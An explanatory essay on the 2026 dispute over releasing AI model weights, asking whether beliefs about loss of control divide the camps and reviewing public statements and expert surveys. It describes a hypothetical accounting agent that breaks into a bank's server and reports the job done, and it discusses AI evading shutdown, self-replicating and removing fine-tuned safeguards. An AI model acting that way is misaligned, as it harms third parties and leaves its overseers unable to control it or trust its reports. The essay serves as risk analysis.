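# Loss-of-control risk and the dispute over releasing AI model weights

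## Open weights, misuse and loss of control

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, so people can use them only through a website, app or programming interface that the company controls. Developers, governments and researchers have argued for years about whether the most powerful models should have open weights, and in July 2026 the argument became a public fight. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against such models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging it not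 to restrict them.

Much of this dispute is about what criminals, terrorists or hostile governments might do with a powerful model. Another fear is that an AI system might do serious damage that no person wanted. One explanation is that this second fear really divides the sides, even when they are arguing about hackers and viruses.

### What a user can do with the weights

A language model computes its output from its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training runs the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better output. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 review of open-weight models that other things also affect performance, such as the model's architecture. But a download normally includes the code for running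 the model, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

Many people loosely call these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions. An outsider can run and alter such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks the release options by openness, from models that no outsider can access, through chat services and access through a programming interface, to models released with weights, data, code and no restrictions on use. The important step for safety is making the weights downloadable, because the developer can no longer control the model after that.

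While a model stays closed, its provider has considerable control over how people use it, because every request goes to computers the provider controls. Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Users who run the weights on their own machines face neither measure. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), filters outside the model do nothing unless the user chooses to run them. Safeguards inside the model, such as its trained habit of refusing certain requests, are harder to remove, but a user can undo any of them with enough fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards are already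 in circulation. The developer also has no record of what the user did.

The same freedom lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and lets a small team adapt one to a language that no large company thinks is worth serving. Some safety research also depends on it, because a programming interface does not expose a model's internal workings.

People get round the safeguards of closed models too, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning through the company's own interface, so the contrast with open models is less stark than it sounds. The strongest open models are also hard to use once downloaded. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, from Tech Policy Press, points out that the hosting site Hugging Face has two million open models and that many of them run on a laptop, but the strongest ones do not. Running and retraining those takes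 substantial computing power and skill, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Why release is irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that users came to download more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have apologised and published a better version, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

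A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo a release. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can still share them. The French company Mistral illustrated this when it released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Fixes are also limited, because a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

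So a developer has to decide using what it knows on the day of release. NTIA noted that most research on what models can do uses models that are already released, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

Supporters of open release mostly accept this fact but dispute how much it matters. Tech Policy Press argues that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, not from the model itself. A criminal who uses somebody else's model was never a customer. On this argument, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose.

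### Two break-ins

Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control is a hypothesised scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Experts who take this scenario seriously disagree about how bad it could get, and some include human extinction among the possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from a slower process in which people give up control by handing so many decisions to AI.

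Today's software could lead to that scenario through misalignment, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because the training goal was a poor substitute for the real one, or because the model learned the wrong goal even though the training goal was sound. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

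Misalignment matters more in an agent, an AI system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. Casper and Mindermann (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents, unlike earlier generative models, act directly on the systems around them. A set of weights needs additional software to become an agent. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, compare the model to an engine, around which someone has to build a working system. For an agent, that surrounding software is called the scaffold, and it gives the model memory, tools, permissions and a loop in which to act. The person who downloads an open-weight model chooses the scaffold.

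Suppose two people download the same model. One is a criminal who fine-tunes away the model's refusals, puts it in a scaffold with hacking tools and tells it to break into a bank and move money, which it does. The other runs a small firm and uses the model as an agent to reconcile her accounts, giving it her email, a browser and a command line. When the bank's website rejects the login, the agent finds a flaw in the bank's server, breaks in through it, copies the statements it needs and reports that the accounts are reconciled.

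The bank's logs look much the same in both cases. But the criminal asked the model for the break-in. Police can look for him, and the prospect of prison might have deterred him. In the accounting case, nobody wanted a break-in, and a filter for malicious requests would not have flagged the user's request. The model broke in because of how training had disposed it to act when something blocks its way. The criminal needs only the model's capability, meaning what it can do, while the accounting case also depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody asks for it.

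The accounting case is misalignment but not yet loss of control, because the owner can still stop the program and call the bank. It would become loss of control if, say, the agent had copied itself to rented servers and continued from there with nobody able to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

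Misuse and loss of control sometimes overlap. A person could deliberately set an agent loose, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free, and that misuse would lead to loss of control. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, as Tse and colleagues note, so the owner of the firm might have made her own agent more dangerous by training it on old invoices.

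People who think that only the criminal's case can lead to catastrophe hold what we can call the tool view, that AI has no aims of its own and so serious harm comes from the people who use it. On the agent view, advanced AI may pursue its own aims and resist correction, partly because agents with very different goals share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation (a thesis known as instrumental convergence). Both views are compatible with the existence of AI products called agents, and the agent view does not require AI to be conscious.

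### The two camps

Most of the technology industry favours open release, at least nominally. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) had more than 270 signatories when Microsoft closed the list. It starts with the history of open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet. In the passages reproduced in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Other supporters of open release care most about power, and want AI to be something that people own and that a handful of companies cannot ration. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* (2024) linked the AI scientist Yann LeCun to the view that the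 danger of catastrophe is overblown, and that misuse is real but not much worse than what the open internet already allows.

The people who worry about AI safety are a looser group. Scott Alexander, a blogger who counts himself among them, describes them in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* as safety advocates, effective altruists, rationalists and pause activists who fear that superintelligent AI could end humanity. Many employees of the leading laboratories share at least part of this worry. In July 2026, 1,324 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The most prominent company on this side is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position the same month. His first concern was authoritarian governments having powerful AI, whether or not they publish the weights.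 His second was the risk of cyberattacks, biological attacks and "serious alignment problems". He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The camps overlap, and neither is uniform. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. Alexander is neutral on open weights and reports that most safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) expects uncontainable AI and wants frontier development stopped, but sees no need to ban open weights. He also works for a company that serves open-weight models. OpenAI signed the industry's letter, while its chief scientist signed the one about pacing. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, jointly produced the framework by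 Tse and colleagues. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had called Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk.

### The claim and its parts

A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they changed it. The word comes from a method for settling disagreements that Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2017) explained to the public. Two people who disagree about one question look for a second question that they also disagree about and whose answer could change either person's mind about the first. For example, if both accept that schools should require uniforms only if uniforms prevent bullying, they can stop arguing about the requirement and investigate whether uniforms prevent bullying.

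Applied to open weights, the conclusion in dispute is whether developers should be free to publish their most capable models, and the proposed crux is whether advanced AI could escape human control. Three separate statements are packed into the idea that this is the hidden crux:

1. The camps differ on whether loss of control is a real prospect.
2. That difference explains their views on release.
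3. Public argument conceals it.

The camps could disagree sharply about loss of control and still hold their views on release for other reasons. danielms holds the agent view but does not conclude that open weights should be banned, because he thinks the danger lies in the closed models inside the leading laboratories. If the disagreement about loss of control explains the dispute over release, people who adopt the agent view should come to want fewer releases, and people who abandon it should come to want more. For the disagreement to be concealed, it must also be true that the belief motivates people while they argue about something else. This need not be dishonest, since someone might talk to legislators about cyberattacks simply because legislators already know what a cyberattack is.

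The dispute has other possible explanations, any of which could sustain it even if the two sides agreed completely about loss of control. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by a writer firmly in favour of open weights, attributes it to disagreement over when a risk justifies restricting a release, and over whether restrictions would make anyone safer or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. Amodei disagreed with the industry's letter partly because he doubts that, in biology, wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Money may also matter, since companies that sell access to closed models and companies that sell chips to everyone benefit from different rules.

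Public statements show what people choose to say and surveys show which beliefs go together, but neither can establish that one belief caused another. Theoretical arguments and official risk assessments can show whether loss of control is a good reason to keep weights closed, but not whether it is anyone's actual reason. Capability measurements, controlled tests and real incidents help show how realistic loss of control is, but give little evidence of who believes in it. China offers a comparison because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while Chinese institutions include loss of control among their red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that people agree in advance to treat as unacceptable.

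## What each side says in public about releasing weights

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the essay he bluntly stated the tool view. He discussed five fears about AI and dismissed four of them: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, destroy jobs, or cause crippling inequality. On the first, he wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive. He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control, and he called the idea that it might decide to kill us a category error. He also complained that people who believe in this danger offer no testable hypothesis and cannot explain what would prove them wrong.

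He accepted only the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. But he argued that governments can prevent and prosecute such acts under existing law, since hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that defenders can use the same AI as attackers. His closing demands, reproduced in an annotated copy on the writer Alan Jacobs's site ayjay, include "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

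The argument from existing law depends on the tool view, because no threat of prison would have stopped the accounting agent from breaking into the bank. Another of Andreessen's arguments does not depend on that view. He wrote that AI is maths and code, that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, and that stopping it would take something like a world government that monitors every computer. If he is right, restrictions would fail whether or not AI has goals, so he could give up the tool view and still oppose restricting open models.

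Jacobs asked in the margin whether people really control AI, since language models had already produced fake court judgments, along with assurances that they were real, though nobody had designed them to do so. Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen describing AI as just "a technical development" and paraphrased him as saying that it responds to prompts. That was a reasonable description of the chatbots of 2023, but it is less accurate for an agent that works for hours after a single instruction.

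### Zuckerberg's changing position

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, divided AI's harms into intentional and unintentional ones in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which he published alongside a new family of Llama models in July 2024. The unintentional harms ranged from small effects of everyday use to catastrophic loss of control over powerful systems. TIME reported that he thought openness was safer for this whole category because more people can examine and improve an open system. He relied on governments and large companies to counter intentional harm, since they could run similar models on far more computing power than a criminal has.

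In the TIME article, the supporter of openness raised unintended harm, while the safety advocates quoted in response talked about misuse. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute expected authoritarian states to repurpose Llama. Andrea Miotti of Control AI pointed out that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to deploy. A journalist selected those remarks, so they are weak evidence of what either man worries about most.

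The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, on thezvi, that Zuckerberg had not addressed loss of control at all. Zuckerberg had in fact included it among unintentional harms, but Mowshowitz had a good objection to Zuckerberg's argument. Public scrutiny makes the open-source operating system Linux safer because a fault mostly hurts the person running it, who therefore wants to fix it, and because there is time to fix it afterwards. Mowshowitz expected neither condition to hold for much more capable AI. He was content with the 2024 release, which he considered safe at that level of ability, but objected to a policy of continuing to release weights as the models improved.

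A year later Zuckerberg seemed to move towards that position. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he acknowledged that the risks of advanced AI might oblige Meta to hold some models back, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025). The same day, he said he expected "a whole different set of safety concerns" as real superintelligence came closer, as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. This looks like a crux, since he expected stronger AI and wanted to release less of it. But he did not say in those remarks whether he feared what people would do with superintelligence or what it would do by itself, and he mentioned a concern about competitors in the same answer.

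By August 2026, Zuckerberg was more specific. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay he signed, has one section on misuse and two more on existential risk and keeping control of superintelligence. He describes the worry that AI could gain so much power that at best it stops serving humanity and at worst endangers it. He also lists AI itself, along with individuals, businesses and governments, as a possible holder of too much power. Yet he hopes superintelligence will be "a tool that empowers everyone", a phrase he had already used in the *Wall Street Journal*, as Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported. Calling AI a "tool" is therefore weak evidence that someone holds the tool view.

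His remedy is a balance of power, in which as many people and businesses as possible have superintelligent agents that follow their own goals, compete, and keep one another in check. He also thinks several laboratories should build models with different values. He considers it most dangerous for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for itself, because no other system could then check them. Zuckerberg therefore treats the possibility of losing control as a reason to spread AI widely, and thinks restricting open models would be a mistake. On the day the essay came out, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

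His argument is weakest on alignment, which he defines as an agent sharing its user's goals rather than its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people will not hand their affairs to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use agents this way, developers must have solved alignment. This does not follow, because wide use would show only that people trust their agents, and people often trust things that later fail them. An agent could reconcile accounts faultlessly for a year and then break into a bank's server the first time a login fails. Agents can keep one another in check on their users' behalf only if they reliably follow their users' goals, which is still in doubt. Competition between laboratories would help somewhat, because a fault in one company's training would then affect only some of the agents.

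Zuckerberg worries more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He argues that a laboratory that refuses to allow this will fall behind, and that a self-improving system that learned to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt could overtake everyone else combined. He writes that any such system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", which contradicts Andreessen's view. He does not think an AI with its own goals is harmful in itself, provided that people hold most of the power. To help people keep that power, he wants most computing capacity to serve goals that people set, and he wants laboratories to watch self-improving systems closely and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour.

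This time the Future of Life Institute responded to Zuckerberg by questioning whether advanced AI can be controlled. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies, and asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far more capable. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, also quote him demanding a government-backed pause in advanced AI development. He did not ask Meta to keep its weights closed in those remarks.

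### Three documents in five days

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter dated 24 July, two and a half weeks before Zuckerberg's essay, and later hosted by Microsoft. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Control here means a company's control over copies of its product. They described a threat from attackers and argued that defenders need models of comparable ability. The letter does not discuss AI acting on its own, and the closest it comes is a remark that closed models may fail undetected.

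The signatories asked policymakers to give more people access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", rather than an assumption that closed systems are safer. That standard is sensible for fraud or hacking, where governments can learn from early cases. Applied strictly to loss of control, it would let governments act only after control had been lost, when acting might no longer help. It therefore rules out the safety camp's central worry as a ground for restriction, though the signatories don't mention that worry and may not have intended this.

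Anthropic published Amodei's reply three days later. His first concern was authoritarian governments and his second was misuse, and he mentioned alignment only in half a sentence alongside misuse. He thought open-weight models might well carry more risk than closed ones, but argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

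That is a good argument about misuse, but it does not work for misalignment. An accident like the one with the accounts would happen at a legitimate business running a misaligned agent. Amodei mentioned alignment a few lines earlier, but this argument is about criminals and terrorists.

He called for tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger model's output), and mandatory safety tests covering alignment as well as cyber and biological risks. He thought the test results should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He added that testing would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part.

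Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' statement of 28 July. Mowshowitz reprinted it in full on thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, progress might run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the tools for slowing development to be ready in case the world needs them, but did not ask for a slowdown now. The statement mentions neither open weights nor misuse.

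Signing committed nobody to much. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The signatories were also a small minority of the staff at their companies. In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

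Some names appear on both sides of that week's argument. OpenAI signed the industry's letter and also endorsed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* as a company. Meta signed the letter, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement. Supporting both is consistent, because the letter doesn't mention automated research and the statement doesn't mention weights.

| Statement | Misuse | AI acting on its own | Main requests |
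|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Accepts it as a real risk | Dismisses it | No regulatory barriers to open source |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Yes | Yes, among unintentional harms | No retreat to closed models |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Not specified | Not specified; new concerns about superintelligence | Care over which models Meta opens |
| Industry letter, 24 July 2026 | Yes, as attackers and defenders | Not explicitly | No premature restrictions; public investment |
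| Anthropic, 27 July 2026 | Yes, at length | One phrase, and one part of the proposed tests | Chip controls, action on distillation, mandatory testing |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Not named | Yes, the main subject | Tools for slowing automated AI development |
| Zuckerberg for Meta, August 2026 | Yes, one section | Yes, two sections | No restrictions on open models; early government access to models in training |

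### Commercial interests

Each side suspects the other of presenting a business interest as a principle. Andreessen compared the campaign to regulate AI to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers supported because it was good for trade. He thought the AI campaign had both kinds of supporter, and that the bootleggers, meaning companies that hope for protection from competition, usually win. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a stake in the outcome. Zuckerberg suggested in 2024 that closed developers' warnings might come from their need to sell access, as TIME reported.

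Zuckerberg's 2024 letter gave some of Meta's business reasons for releasing weights. He complained that Apple limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a cut of its revenue, and he hoped Llama would become an industry standard. Meta can also afford to give models away because it earns its money elsewhere. PPC Land put Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion a quarter and noted that the word "advertising" does not appear in the August essay.

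Other signatories of the industry letter, such as Nvidia and Dell, sell the hardware that people need to run models themselves. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei denied that he wanted protection from competition, and he opposed the ban that would have provided it most directly. But he supports a crackdown on distillation, which would also protect Anthropic because cheaper rivals could no longer learn so much from its models. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that you can "learn from anything you can observe", a position that suits his company, which has struggled to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

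Meta's changes of course fit its commercial interests fairly well. Zuckerberg cited both safety and competitors when he became more cautious about releasing weights in 2025. When he announced in August 2026 that Meta would resume open releases, he explained that its new laboratory was now "up and running" and did not claim that anyone had made progress on the dangers of superintelligence. He did promise Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, so safety has some formal place in the decision.

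Self-interest explains other positions less well. OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter even though they sell access to closed models, but the letter does not oblige them to release anything. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, called Zuckerberg's essay self-serving but agreed with him about open source because it fears a future in which oligarchs control everything. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for ways to slow their own industry. Their request could still serve their employers, since a slowdown for everyone would suit companies that are afraid to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the laboratories want government involved because they fear losing ground to less cautious rivals.

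### How hidden the belief is

The industry letter does not mention AI acting on its own, perhaps because the signatories hold the tool view and prefer not to advertise it, or because they picked arguments that work on officials. Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off restrictions by the current US government, and officials who worry about Chinese competition and cyberattacks will listen to arguments about competition and cyberdefence. A letter with so many signatories also has to leave out whatever they disagree about. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta both signed, and their leaders have published opposite views on whether AI can have goals.

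Some signatories may never have given loss of control much thought. A writer for Platformer found that the chief executives he talks to mostly cannot imagine superintelligence causing significant job losses, let alone anything worse. Someone who assumes that software does what people tell it to is not concealing an opinion about loss of control. That assumption could still shape their views on releasing weights, and they would have no reason to mention it.

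The evidence of tactful wording is more direct on the safety side. Mowshowitz praised *Pacing the Frontier* for leaving out the full scale of the threat, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, disliked the vagueness. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments and hack companies, while the signatories meant machines that displace humanity. Nolan thought the careful language might reflect the political climate, since the Trump administration had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another.

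All three were interpreting the text from outside, but their reading is plausible. The signatories softened only their description of how bad things might get. They still told the US government plainly that people might lose the ability to control AI systems.

Their beliefs about loss-of-control risk are therefore not hidden. Andreessen denied in print that AI has goals, and his firm, a16z, has since reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast in which he makes the same case. Zuckerberg and Amodei have both put their names to warnings about loss of control. But public statements usually lack an argument connecting these beliefs to a position on releasing weights. One Monday, Amodei discussed weights almost entirely in terms of governments and misuse, and the next day he signed a warning about loss of control that did not mention weights.

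People who connect loss of control to the release of weights draw different conclusions. Andreessen argued that AI is a tool and that its release should therefore be unrestricted. Zuckerberg now takes loss of control seriously but also argues for wide release, because he fears a single superintelligence in one laboratory more than many in circulation. He and Aguirre now agree that AI could escape human control, but they disagree about whether spreading it widely would make that less likely.

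## What surveys of experts show about the two beliefs

Executives and campaigners choose their words for an audience, whereas researchers who answer an anonymous survey have less reason to be tactful. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the tool view and the agent view directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.)

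Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Field had used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety arguments from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

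| Statement, shortened | All: share agreeing | Safety researchers: average | Academics: average | Industry: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
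| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

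More than a third of respondents thought that future AIs will be tools without goals, but about half expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The three professions hardly differed on whether AIs would develop these drives, but they differed much more on whether people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. This suggests that safety researchers differ from the others more because they doubt that anyone could stop such an AI than because they expect it to have drives.

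Field then looked at which answers went together. People who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work, a cluster Field called "AI as a controllable tool". Those who agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge tended to be concerned about catastrophe, a cluster Field called "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Beliefs about control are therefore associated with views on at least one policy question, how fast development should go. That question is separate from release, since a laboratory can develop AI quickly without releasing its weights.

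The clusters are groups of statements that are more loosely related than the clusters' names suggest, and Field did not show that individual experts divide neatly into two camps. Some correlations in Field's diagram of the clusters are as low as 0.25, which means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Academics' average answers about tools and off switches are close to the midpoint of the scale, which could mean that academics are split into two opposed camps or that many are undecided.

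### Do sceptics know the arguments?

The agent view rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals would share many intermediate aims. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Among those who knew the idea better, 29% expected AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research.

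People could equally be reading this research because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and shared the concerns, so even a few of them would strengthen the correlation.

The survey included an experiment that could have shown whether reading warnings changes respondents' opinions. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and the changes were too small to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would be persuaded if they heard the arguments.

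The sample is a bigger problem because nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not take part, and those who did may care unusually strongly about the subject. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to another survey of AI researchers. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys may attract junior people and those who are eager to be heard. Field's safety group was also tiny. Apparently only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh. Field also reports no question about releasing weights, so the survey cannot show what either cluster thinks about open models.

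### Eight weeks of argument

Over April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put 11 sceptics about AI risk in touch with 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The concerned participants were specialists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

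The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and held moderated video calls in pairs. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the political response to AI as their reason. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with the concerned group's arguments does not explain these sceptics' views.

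The organisers wanted to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each candidate question was to get the answer yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. From this the organisers worked out the estimate for a no. A good crux for two people is a question whose answer should, on average, leave them closer together than they are now. If *p* is the chance of a yes, then:

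expected gap = *p* × (gap after a yes) + (1 − *p*) × (gap after a no)

The strongest crux was about losing control, namely whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to replicate by themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

Take Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases). Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. After a yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. After a no, Yael would come down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, which would leave about 19 points. Between them they thought a yes about 22% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, so the best question they found would close only about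 5% of the disagreement. (They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. The simple formula above gives about 21.7 points.)

Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if testers did not find the dangerous abilities. If testers did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought this only 1% likely. Three of the 11 concerned participants would have found such a result reassuring. Some of the concerned group argued that it would show that testers can catch such abilities, or that it would prompt governments to act. The question also covered only what a model could do, not what it would tend to do, and one sceptic pointed out that a model able to do these things might do them badly or never harm anyone.

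The 5% measures how much one test result by 2030 would change forecasts about 2100, not how much of the dispute loss of control explains. Someone who starts at 0.1% cannot expect to lower or raise that figure much. A separate set of forecasts is more useful here because participants had to say how a catastrophe would happen. The concerned group's median was 12% for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, against 0.02% for the sceptics. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics were slightly more pessimistic about misuse causing a large fall in human wellbeing, at 4% against 2%.

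This is the best survey evidence that people who disagree about AI risk disagree mainly about AI acting on its own. The organisers chose the two groups for their opposite views on existential risk, which guaranteed a large gap, but not for their views on what causes that risk.

### Why scepticism about risk need not settle release

Some sceptics held the tool view and expected AI's effects to be much like the internet's, while others expected agents that people or other AIs would keep under control. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. Someone who expects that change to take four centuries can accept the agent view and still see no reason to hold back a model this year.

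People who assign a low probability to the risk are not always relaxed about policy. One sceptic regarded a 1% risk as high. Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. If most people reasoned this way, the two groups could make very different forecasts and still agree about open weights.

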